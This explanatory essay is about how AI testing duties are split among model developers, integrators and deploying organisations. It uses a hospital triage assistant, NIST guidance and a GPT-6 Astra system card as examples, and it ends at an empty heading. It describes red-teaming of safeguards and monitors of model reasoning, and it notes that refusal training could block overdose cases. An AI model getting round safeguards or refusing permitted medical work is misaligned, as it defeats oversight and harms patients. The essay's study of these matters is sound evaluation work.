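# Dividing AI testing duties between model developers and the organisations that deploy them

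## Who is in the chain, and the two kinds of testing

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. EU law calls a similar category a general-purpose AI model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for both models and finished systems. Many organisations that rely on a foundation model buy a product from a software company, which pays for access to a model that another firm built.

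Many proposals for regulating AI divide testing between two parties in this chain. The firm that trained the model tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a weapon. The organisation that uses the product checks that it performs well enough in its own setting. Whether this split makes sense depends largely on what each party can see and how different the two kinds of test are.

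### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant to help decide which patients in its emergency department a doctor should see first. The assistant reads each patient's arrival notes and test results and flags some patients for urgent review. A software company makes the assistant using a language model that another firm trained. That firm sells access to the same model to thousands of other customers, including law firms, game studios and people writing wedding speeches.

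The firm that trained the model is the developer. The software company is the integrator, because it builds a product on someone else's model, and the hospital is the deployer, because it uses the product in its own work. Together they form a value chain. The three names match those in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a position paper from BSA, a software trade group. Its main principle is that a company's duties should fit its role. BSA has a stake in how duties are assigned, but its description of the roles is useful even to readers who reject the principle. One organisation can hold two roles. If the hospital's own IT department had built the assistant on a rented model, the hospital would be both integrator and deployer.

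Other writers use the same words differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the company in the middle that adapts the model the "deployer" and the hospital the "user". Under the EU AI Act, the hospital is the deployer, and the software company is a provider if it supplies the assistant as its own. A rule that "the deployer must validate the system" would therefore apply to the software company under the first definition and to the hospital under the second. Reed and colleagues also include the "recipient", a position that the other lists tend to leave out. The recipient experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. In this example, the recipient is the patient.

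### The model, the product and the product in use

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, separates an AI model from an AI system. The model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. The system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters, into something people can use. BSA compares the model to an engine and the system to the car around it. For the hospital, there is one more step, from the system itself to the system in use, which is like the car in traffic.

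The model's ability to explain the signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a property of the model itself, as is any ability to write working attack code. Whether the assistant flags a feverish patient with low blood pressure is a property of the product, because it depends on the instructions the software company wrote for the model, which parts of the patient's record reach it, and the score at which a flag appears. Whether patients in danger get a doctor sooner depends on the product in use, including the nurses' note-taking habits and the chance that anyone looks at the screen at four in the morning.

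The same product can give much less reliable flags in a different setting. Suppose the assistant catches 90% of the patients who need urgent review and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. In an emergency department where 50 of every 1,000 arrivals need urgent review, staff see 45 correct flags and 190 false ones, so about one flag in five is right. In a walk-in clinic where only 10 in 1,000 need urgent review, they see 9 correct flags and 198 false ones, so about one in 23 is right. Staff who see 22 false alarms for every real one will probably start ignoring them, which makes the 90% catch rate much less useful. This example also assumes that both rates stay the same in the clinic, which they may not.

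The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance on measuring technology. Its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing also warns, more generally, that a system may appear to work well in one evaluation but do worse where people and organisations interact with it differently.

### Capability, performance, verification, validation, monitoring

Capability means what a model can do when someone gets the best out of it. Performance means how well a model or product does on a given set of cases under given conditions. They differ in the way a student's best ever exam mark differs from their average over the year, and most of the confusion between the two kinds of AI testing comes from treating capability and performance as the same thing. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines, blurs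 this distinction in its glossary, which defines "model performance" partly as capability and notes that the term need not include accuracy.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as the question "did I build the right system?" Suppose the hospital's contract requires the assistant to respond within ten seconds and to flag every patient whose blood oxygen is below 90%. Checking those two requirements is verification. Validation would reveal that the assistant could meet both and still be of little use, because the contract did not mention patients whose danger shows only in a nurse's free-text remark ("not himself, wife worried").

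NIST similarly illustrates the pair with a supplier who verifies a system against the client's specifications and a buyer who validates that it meets the buyer's business needs. It adds that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's particular requirements, while verification requires only the specification. This matters in the later debate because a developer with thousands of customers cannot validate its model for each of them in this sense, however good its laboratory is.

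A draft international specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes the same distinction, and describes the needs behind validation as both explicit and implied. The implied needs are the harder ones to validate because nobody has written them down. NIST treats verification and validation as types of evaluation, whereas ISO/IEC treats evaluation as one of several methods, alongside mathematical proof and simulation, for analysing whether a system passes verification and validation. In August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still inviting comments on how to define all these terms, so a legal duty to "validate" rests on a term that the standards bodies have not finished defining.

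Monitoring is measurement that continues after a system has gone into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), another NIST report, includes any kind of measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. It gives two reasons why tests before release cannot replace monitoring: controlled tests miss the variety of real use, and AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input. The assistant might flag a patient on one reading of the notes and miss the same patient on the next, so a single clean run through a set of old cases would not guarantee the same results on a second run. Monitoring would also pick up changes in the hospital, such as a new laboratory that reports its results in a different format.

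### Two questions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause grave harm, such as by developing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Some of these evaluations also cover harm that a model might cause by acting on its own. Local validation tests whether a product works well enough where it is deployed, by measuring it on the deployer's own cases, users and workflow.

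Tests for grave harm should measure the most that a model can do under determined effort. Someone who wants to break into a power company's network will rephrase a request fifty times, attach other software to the model, or train it further if they can. One success in a hundred attempts may be enough. NIST therefore advises evaluators to use these methods to maximise the model's performance on the test tasks, and then to allow for any gap between their own resources and those of a real attacker. Under the draft's definition, a model still counts as dual-use even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, because the capability remains if someone gets around them.

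The hospital has one product with one set of instructions, and it needs to know how that product usually behaves across all the patients who come in. One excellent catch in a hundred cases is not enough to reassure it.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $s(x, e)$ be the score on a task or case $x$ when someone runs the model with set-up $e$, where the set-up includes the prompts, the attached tools and any further training. The model's capability on a dangerous task $x$ is $\max_e s(x, e)$, the best result over every set-up that a determined person could afford. The assistant's performance at the hospital is the average of $s(x, e_0)$ over the cases $x$ that the hospital really sees, where $e_0$ is the single set-up that the software company ships. The formulas share neither their cases nor their set-ups, and one takes a maximum where the other takes an average. (The average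 is itself a simplification. A hospital would also want separate figures for, say, children and patients who speak little English, since a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.)

An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore keep adjusting the prompts until the model does its best. The hospital's staff should not do this during validation. If they reworded each case until the right flag appeared, their figures would not measure how the product performs when nurses use it.

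Passing one test is therefore weak evidence of passing the other. If the developer finds that its model gives no serious help with making a pathogen, the hospital still doesn't know whether the assistant can read its abbreviations, or whether it flags too few elderly patients because their fevers run lower. A weak model might pass the danger test because it is weak, then fail at triage for the same reason. NIST cautions that results on one task may not be reliable evidence even about another that looks related. *The Singapore Consensus* also reports consistent gaps between AI agents' apparent abilities on benchmarks (standardised tests) and what they do reliably in real work.

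The inference is just as poor in the other direction. Six months of excellent triage would show that the assistant handles patient notes well. It would be almost no evidence about what the same model does when a stranger asks for attack code through a different product, because nobody in the emergency department asks for that, and the person who might misuse the model is probably not at the hospital.

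The two results are partly linked, however. Some of the biological knowledge that makes a model useful in medicine would also help a poisoner, so a more capable model may well do better at triage but show more dangerous abilities on the danger test. Safeguards can also interfere with medical use. A model trained to refuse questions about toxic doses might refuse to process the notes of a patient who has taken an overdose, which the hospital would record as a missed emergency even though the developer would record the refusal as a success.

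### The division, and the company in the middle

In the simplest form of the proposed division, the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and the deployer validates the product on its own cases before relying on it, with monitoring afterwards. The usual reason is that each party tests what it is best placed to know about. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, makes the underlying point that the parties have different degrees and kinds of control.

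Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability in applications of language models, list what each party contributes. The developer supplies the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The application's builder supplies the prompts, the connections to other data and the guardrails. The deploying organisation sets the rules for human review and decides who may overrule the output. For the hospital's assistant, a typical arrangement would look like this:

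| | Developer | Software company (integrator) | Hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Holds them | Usually has only paid access to the running model | No |
| Training data | Holds it | Only data it used for any further training | No |
| Product settings | No | Holds them | Perhaps a few, such as the threshold for a flag |
| Patient records | No | Only what the hospital shares | Holds them |
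| Outcomes for patients | No | Only what the hospital reports | Holds them, if it follows patients up |

Contracts and technology can change these entries. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the software company and even the hospital can hold a copy. The bottom row is less certain than it looks, because a patient whom the assistant passed over may go home and fall ill under another hospital's care. No column is complete under any ordinary arrangement, and Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in the chain has a full picture of how the whole system works.

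The row for product settings is hard to assign in a two-party division, because the developer never sees those settings and the hospital may see little more than flags on a screen. A 2023 BSA paper covered only developers and deployers, with a bank that uses AI for loan decisions as its example of a deployer. BSA's three-party version of 2026 adds the company in the middle, which it calls an integrator. It says integrators generally have information about the changes they made, but usually lack direct insight into how the developer built the model or how customers later use the product. Some integrators only connect the model to an application. Others train it further on new data, known as fine-tuning, so the model that reaches the hospital is not quite the one the developer tested.

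The integrator could count as a second developer, as a deployer of the model, or as neither, and a rule that names only two parties leaves the choice to whoever interprets it. There may also be several such companies. Reed and colleagues describe chains with several intermediaries, and point out that a risk can arise from the way the parts interact rather than from any one company's decision. For example, if the developer updates the model behind the assistant, the new version may tend to put its reasoning before its conclusion. The software company's program looks for the word "urgent" in the first line of each answer, where it would now appear less often. The program would then flag fewer cases, even though the update could pass every danger test and the software company had not changed its code. The hospital would find out only if it was still counting the flags.

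## The division in NIST's guidance, and the arguments for and against it

NIST organises its advice by kind of work rather than kind of company, so it does not have to decide whether the software company is a developer or a deployer. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, is a voluntary profile that applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risk to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, from help with weapons to confident falsehoods, and suggests about 200 actions in a series of tables. Each table covers one aim of the general framework, such as regular checks for safety risks, and ends with a list of the relevant "AI Actor Tasks".

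NIST's *Appendix A* to the general framework defines those tasks. Development tasks are the work of building a model, including training and testing it. Deployment tasks are decisions about how people will use the system, such as running a pilot or checking that it works with older software. System integrators, software developers and end users can all do deployment tasks, so the category includes both the software company and the hospital. Testing is a separate category that covers the whole life of a system. It includes validating and assessing the model during development, validating the system at deployment, and monitoring it in operation.

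That is close to the division between developers and deployers, except that NIST divides the testing by stage and doesn't specify which company does it. The profile has the same gap. NIST warns that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers, but leaves each organisation to decide which ones apply to it. A hospital, for example, would have to work out for itself which of the 200 actions are its responsibility.

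### What the profile asks for

Some of the profile's advice on dangerous capabilities is clearly meant for developers. One action, which only a developer can take, is to write a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model, so as to check it periodically for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A broader action is to set policies for evaluating risky capabilities and the strength of safeguards before and after deployment, using internal and external evaluators. NIST labels both actions "Governance and Oversight", which is the work of senior managers and boards in every organisation in the chain.

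Two other actions are to verify that a system properly handles requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and to test regularly whether people can get around its safety measures. The tasks listed under that table include deployment, operation and testing, but not development. On a literal reading, the hospital should test how its triage assistant responds to requests for help with nerve gas. This could be useful, because the software company's instructions might weaken refusals that the developer trained into the model. But the same table also calls for searching the training data for weapons information, and the hospital doesn't have that data.

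So the labels are better read as a list of people who might have something to contribute, not as a list of who does what. This matters because voluntary guidance can become law. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, warned in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that policymakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, and gave Colorado as its example. A legislature that copied these labels into a statute could give a hospital a duty it could not perform.

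NIST's wording and labels match better for actions that concern context. It gives only the deployment label to the action of determining and documenting, with help from experts in the field, the setting in which people will use a system. Another action is to evaluate performance in real-world scenarios, which may reveal problems that controlled tests miss. NIST advises organisations that use another company's model to reassess the risks of any use that the initial testing did not cover. It also suggests contract clauses that let a customer evaluate its supplier's processes and standards.

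The model's developer has almost certainly never tested it on emergency triage at this hospital, so the software company or the hospital would have to do that reassessment. The contract clause might let one of them see how the developer tested the model, but a developer with thousands of customers may decline to sign it.

In an appendix, NIST explains why tests before deployment may not reflect how a system performs afterwards. Testers may apply them unsystematically or under conditions unlike those of the eventual use. Passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model is reliable in the profession, because the exam was designed for people. A person who can answer the hard questions can usually also do the easy parts of the job, but this should not be assumed of a model. Attempts to break a model's safeguards may also fail to measure how reliable it is in ordinary use. NIST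 expects the gap between benchmarks and real use to widen for generative AI because small changes in wording can alter the output and people use these systems in many different settings.

This is a good argument for local validation, but it also counts against relying too heavily on the developer's danger tests. Developers run those tests in laboratories too, while the people whose behaviour the tests are meant to predict work elsewhere, with their own tools and as much time as they like.

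### A profile that does assign the work

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, goes further than NIST. It is mainly for developers of large models, and one of its highest-priority steps is a rule for dividing up risk-assessment tasks. Under this rule, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to do something constructive, or could develop that capability. It should also do so if its information or capability is substantially greater than that of others in the chain.

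Under this rule, the developer does any testing that needs the model's internals or its training data, and the deploying organisation does any testing that needs patients, nurses and outcomes. The phrase about developing capability means that a large company cannot avoid a task by never hiring anyone who could do it.

The rule can give the same task to more than one organisation, because each half can apply to a different one. The software company and the hospital might both know enough to check whether the assistant understands local abbreviations, in which case both should do it. The rule can also leave a task with nobody. Suppose a failure arises from the combination of the developer's update, the software company's program and the hospital's note-taking. If each organisation understands a third of the problem, none knows enough to act and none knows much more than the others. Barrett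 and colleagues partly cover this by asking developers to consider, before release, what downstream systems could reasonably be expected to add to the model, such as access to tools. That should work better for a web browser, which thousands of products will add, than for one hospital's note-taking habits.

### Reasons for giving a test to one party

The Berkeley rule is based on information and capability. Lawyers and economists have proposed several other grounds. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), a law-journal article on how the Act divides duties along the supply chain, combines capability with three of them: control, foreseeability and benefit.

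Control is the most familiar principle, because product law already puts the main duties on manufacturers, who control the design. It supports the usual division for the hospital's assistant, but it is harder to apply when a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Teichmann accepts lighter duties in that case because the developer has given up control over later use. But the developer chose to give up control, and lighter duties would reward that choice. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer cannot shut down what others build with the weights, and they advise releasing such models in stages first. On their view, the developer's tests matter most just before release, while it can still decide not to go ahead.

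Under a foreseeability rule, whoever can foresee a harm is responsible for testing for it. A developer can foresee that a language model might help someone write malicious software, and a hospital can foresee that tired doctors will rely too much on a diagnostic tool (one of Teichmann's examples). But if a party's duty covers only the harms it actually foresees, it has a reason not to look for others. Lawyers usually deal with this by asking what the party could reasonably have foreseen if it had looked.

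Teichmann's notion of capability covers skill, money and technical access, so it includes most of the argument from information. A hospital that uses a model only through a paid API, for example, cannot explain how the model works internally. But where the developer can share its test results and the model's known limits, requiring it to do so may be better than reassigning the test. Patient records are harder to share because of privacy, and developers guard their model weights closely.

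The argument from benefit is that whoever profits from a system should pay for its risks, as a polluter should pay for cleaning up. Teichmann adds that if suppliers had all the duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because the supplier had certified it. The benefit principle is more useful for dividing the cost of testing than for deciding who does which test, because everyone in the supply chain benefits. It might justify making the developer help pay for the hospital's validation, even though only the hospital can carry it out.

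The last ground comes from the economics of accident law. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For testing, the answer depends heavily on how many customers a single result covers. Suppose a test costs the developer $C$ and would cost each customer $c$, and that one result from the developer holds good for $k$ customers. The developer is the cheaper tester when

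$$C < k\,c.$$

The division has intuitive appeal because a result about what a model can do applies to everyone who builds on it, whereas a result about triage in one emergency department applies to very little else. To use invented figures, suppose a thorough evaluation of a model's help with pathogens costs the developer \$2 million, and 3,000 companies build on the model. Even if each company could do a rough version for \$20,000, together they would spend \$60 million and probably learn less. A hospital, by contrast, might spend \$30,000 reviewing 500 old cases from one emergency department. If the developer did that review instead, it would have to pay its own staff and get the records, and the result would still hold only for that department.

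The software company falls between these two cases. The result of a test of whether its program still reads the model's answers correctly after an update would apply to every hospital it supplies, but not to the developer's other customers. The table assesses that test, and one from each end of the chain, on the five grounds.

| Ground | Can the model help someone make a pathogen? | Does the program still find the word "urgent" after an update? | Does the assistant flag enough elderly patients? |
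|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Developer | Developer for the update, software company for the program | Software company for the settings, hospital for how staff use them |
| Information and skill | Developer | Software company | Hospital |
| Foreseeability | Developer | Software company, if it knows an update is coming | Hospital and software company |
| Benefit | Mainly the developer | All three | Software company and hospital |
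| Lowest cost | Developer | Software company | Hospital for its own patients, software company for a fault that affects every hospital |

All five grounds support assigning the pathogen test to the developer, so this half of the division is hard to dispute. The tests in the other two columns both need the software company. A law that mentioned only the developer and the hospital would leave out the software company, which could do the middle test most cheaply.

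### Risks that show up only across many users

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation covers what a model produces, human-interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use it, and systemic-impact evaluation covers its effects on institutions, the economy and society. The paper gives model developers the main responsibility for the first layer and application builders the main responsibility for the second. Outside parties, including governments, have a larger part in evaluating systemic impact, and the responsibilities overlap. The paper's central point is that context determines whether a capability causes harm, so capability results alone cannot establish whether a system is safe.

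The usual division gives no one the job of testing the systemic layer. Suppose 400 hospitals buy assistants built on the same model, and the model misreads one rare combination of drugs. Each hospital sees two such patients a year, too few for anyone there to notice a pattern, but together the hospitals see 800. The developer might have caught the error if it had happened to test that combination, but it never sees the patients. NIST includes this sort of risk in its profile as "algorithmic monoculture", meaning that many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way at the same time. Noticing the pattern would take someone who could pool results from many hospitals, which could be a regulator, or the software company if its contracts allowed it.

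### Giving most of the testing to developers

Few companies develop large models, and those companies have the most expertise. A regulator could watch a dozen developers more easily than tens of thousands of hospitals, banks and employers. The Berkeley team's *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, argued for making safety standards mandatory for developers, including standards for evaluation procedures, and for giving regulators enough authority and money to enforce them.

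Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise that a developer can establish safety by testing a model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) they use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. A company's IT department could send the same words for a good reason. The danger comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to, and a model that refused to write any such email would be useless for office work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

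AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, made a similar point in its submission. It observed that summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising possible threats from a terrorist organisation, although the technical task is the same.

This argument is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe because its developer tested it, but a much weaker objection to the testing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want adversarial testing to give early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, which requires someone to measure what the model can do. Defences outside the model also vary with the harm. Email filters, for example, already catch a great deal of phishing. Where outside defences are weak, more depends on what the developer finds and whether it then withholds the model.

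In the hospital's case Narayanan and Kapoor seem simply right, so a developer-heavy scheme would still need someone to validate the product locally.

### Giving most of it to deployers

The case for the opposite scheme is that deployers choose what to use AI for and are closest to the people it affects. AI Alliance argues that a developer cannot feasibly anticipate every use of its model, and that a company further down the chain is often better placed to reduce the risk. This is persuasive for testing how a model performs in a particular setting, but testing for dangerous capabilities this way would mean thousands of customers repeating a specialist evaluation, most of them badly. Teichmann notes that deployers typically lack the expertise and computing power for such work, and take the model as given. They would also have little reason to do it, because someone who wants to misuse the model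 can do so through another product.

A different criticism applies to both schemes and to the simple division. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that debates about AI policy tend to assume that products work, when many deployed products do not. They sorted the failures into several kinds. Some products attempt tasks that no system could do, such as reading a person's criminality from their face. Others are poorly engineered, or fail only in real conditions. Sellers have also exaggerated or invented what some products can do.

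Local validation is the natural remedy for products that break down under real conditions, but it is a poor remedy for products that never worked as well as the vendor claimed. Under the simple division, nobody has to show beforehand that the triage assistant works in any emergency department. By the time the hospital finds out that the vendor exaggerated, it has probably paid for the assistant and spent months connecting it to its records.

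A supporter of the division could reply that success in other hospitals would not prove the assistant works in this one. That is true, but evidence from three or four hospitals would at least screen out products that work nowhere, so hundreds of buyers would not each have to discover that the same product doesn't work. The software company is the obvious party to produce this evidence, since it makes the claims and one set of trials would inform all its customers. The hospital would then have the narrower and cheaper job of checking whether the results hold for its own patients.

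### Sharing the work

Industry groups mostly ask for shared responsibility. Two did so in response to the first draft of NIST's separate guidelines on misuse, which concentrate on developers. SIIA asked NIST to cover the entire value chain, as AI 600-1 does, and to avoid "unrealistic expectations of developers". It argued that the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how. AI Alliance said the guidelines should cover either everyone in the chain or only the risks that developers are uniquely positioned to mitigate. Otherwise, it said, developers would have to micromanage what their customers do.

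Both groups represent companies that build models as well as companies that use them, so some of their members would gain from lighter duties on developers. AI Alliance objected to advice that developers should be able to withdraw access to a model or monitor its use after release, because this is inconsistent with publishing the weights. The objection is still sound, since nobody could monitor what strangers do with a downloaded copy on their own computers. But that is a reason to test harder before publication, and AI Alliance uses it to argue for spreading the work.

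The AI Alliance's two options would also have very different effects. If the guidelines covered everyone, a task taken from the developer would be given to someone else. If they covered only the tasks that developers alone can do, a developer could drop a task without anyone else taking it up. The software company would have no instruction to do the work, even though it might be able to.

The main objection to sharing is that it tends to move work onto whoever has the least power to refuse. A small hospital has to accept a developer's standard terms or go without the model. If those terms make the customer responsible for checking that the model is suitable, the hospital takes on part of the testing without any additional access or staff. Teichmann notes that model providers are often major technology companies while deployers may be much smaller, but still defends shared responsibility,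 on condition that each party's share matches what it controls, can foresee, gains from and is able to do. Teichmann gives the example of accuracy, where the provider trains a robust model and discloses its known limits, the integrator validates it for the particular application, and the deployer monitors how well it keeps working.

That condition answers the objection in theory, but someone has to enforce it, and a contract between unequal parties is not enough to do that. NIST advises organisations to check their suppliers' contracts for unusual terms that increase or defer liability in unexpected ways, and to make sure the contracts settle who is responsible for incidents and for changes to the system over time. This is sensible advice for a large bank with its own lawyers, but a rural hospital may spot a bad clause and have to sign anyway, which is an argument for putting the minimum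 shares into law.

Sharing can also mean that several parties run a test together. For some failures, such as the update that lost the word "urgent", this is the only kind of test likely to work. If the developer gave its customers a month's access to the new version, the software company could run the assistant on it using a few hundred old cases from the hospital. But each of the three may assume that one of the others has checked. Making one party, here probably the software company, responsible for making sure the joint test happens would remove most of that risk without requiring it to do all the work.

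### Bringing in outsiders

Every scheme so far lets an organisation judge a product it wants to sell or has already bought. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong interest in tests that find no problems. A hospital manager who has just persuaded the board to buy an AI assistant has a strong interest in this too, though it is less obvious.

NIST recommends policies for independent evaluation that match the type and robustness of the evaluation to the risk. It also advises checking that the people who run structured feedback exercises, such as organised attempts to make a model misbehave, did not help develop that model. In its definitions of tasks, it says the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want outside parties whose incentives align with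 the public's to lead adversarial testing.

Independent testing is compatible with any of the other schemes, because the party responsible for a test need not carry it out. The developer could be responsible for having its model tested for dangerous capabilities, while a government institute runs the tests. Several hospitals could jointly pay a university to validate the triage assistant, which would be cheaper for each hospital and might reveal a fault too rare for any one of them to notice.

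Outsiders, however, depend for access on the parties whose work they are checking. An evaluator given only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, may underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The university team would need patient records from every hospital, along with the software company's settings and advance notice of each update. It would also need permission to publish a bad result, since the software company's standard contract may forbid publishing one.

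## What developers test for: dangerous capabilities

SIIA and AI Alliance were objecting to the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines. The second draft, which NIST published in January 2025, still concentrates on developers, but it adds a section on others in the AI supply chain and a longer account of how to measure risk. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and does not appear to have issued a final version since. The procedure below is therefore voluntary draft advice, though large developers already do something close to it.

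NIST starts with the initial developer because the developer knows most about how it built the model and what the model can do before anyone adapts it. The developer can also act early, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which benefits every product built on the model. Finally, it decides how the model first becomes available.

NIST asks less of the software company and the hospital. They can start from the developer's information and review the whole procedure if necessary, focusing on two of its seven objectives: reducing the risk before deployment and watching for misuse afterwards. NIST recommends another objective, measuring the risk, to outside evaluators but does not single it out for the company or the hospital.

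The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes accidental harm. An AI assistant that overlooks sepsis in a patient is therefore outside their scope, even if many hospitals use it. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, accepted the narrow scope but urged developers not to use it as a reason to neglect other risks.

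### From a threat to a score

Before training a model, the developer starts by writing a list of threat profiles. Each one describes who might misuse the model, what harm they could do, which tasks they would have to complete and how the model might help with each task. For example, a criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom has to find a weakness, turn it into a working attack, spread through the network unnoticed and collect the money. A language model might help a great deal with creating the attack but hardly at all with collecting the money. The developer can estimate how much the model would help by looking at what people have done with similar models already in use.

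What NIST wants to know is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This is hard to get from a test score. If the gang's chance of completing step $i$ is $p_i$, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all $n$ steps is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Suppose the four chances are 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that raises the second chance to 40% raises the overall chance to 2%. A good test of the second step could detect that fourfold rise, but it could not show that the overall chance was 0.5% to begin with. That figure depends on how criminals work and how well hospitals defend themselves, and an AI company may know little about either.

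Developers then choose tasks to measure. Testing the real task is often dangerous or illegal, so NIST lists substitutes, such as a harmless version of the task, a single step of it, or an easier task that needs similar skills. Easier tasks are mainly useful for ruling a danger out. A model that cannot find a flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to find one in a web browser, but a model that can may still fail on the browser. NIST therefore suggests starting with automated tests that take few resources and running better ones if the results are worrying or unclear. The better ones include uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and researchers measure how much that help improves their results.

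Evaluators then try to get the model's best score, but safety training can lower it by making the model refuse questions. A simple count of right answers doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a question about viruses from one that can't answer it. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse, or count every refusal as correct to get an upper estimate.

Developers often compare a model's score with the performance of human experts. They reason that a model that beats most specialists at solving laboratory problems could replace a specialist an attacker lacks. Where no such baseline exists, someone has to choose a threshold score.

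### From a score to a release

If the model has a dangerous capability, the developer should then test whether its safeguards keep people from using that capability. NIST recommends assigning this test to a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and giving the team at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The team should be independent of the developer and have no reason to want the safeguards to hold.

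If each attempt to get round a safeguard has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 7% after 15 attempts and about 92% after 500. A red team that stops after an afternoon may therefore report a safeguard as sound when a patient attacker would get through it within a week.

NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, then with them, then inside a finished product. The developer can do the first two. For the third, it would need the triage assistant and thousands of other products it has never seen. The software company has the assistant but probably has no red team. It would make sense for the developer to give the software company a set of attacks to run itself. The guidelines do ask developers to tell their customers what steps to take against misuse.

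Finally, the developer estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. NIST advises leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after the tests end. But each developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same results and make opposite decisions.

### A released model: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, is a detailed example of a system card, a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each.

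In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it used four sets of questions about procedures and what can go wrong with them. The last column gives the expert score OpenAI used as its threshold.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
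|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The score in the third row depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63%). OpenAI's adjusted total of 54 includes another 16 that the model refused or only partly answered, because it might have known the answers.

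The Critical level in biology includes being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests for this, but OpenAI admits that the thresholds were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used a statistical baseline.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, without offering it any ideas. It produced a working attack in 29 hours, but on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also broke into a well-protected operating system within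 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

Astra stayed below the High threshold for self-improvement. It solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, some of which had taken experienced staff days to fix.

OpenAI released the model despite the Critical result, after strengthening its safeguards, including a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions as it uses tools. An internal safety group reviewed a longer confidential report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders judged them sufficient for a public launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. Outsiders can check much of the reasoning about capability, since the scores and thresholds are public. They have much less information for checking the judgement that the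 safeguards were sufficient, on which the release depended.

### A model that OpenAI held back: GPT-6.1 Astra

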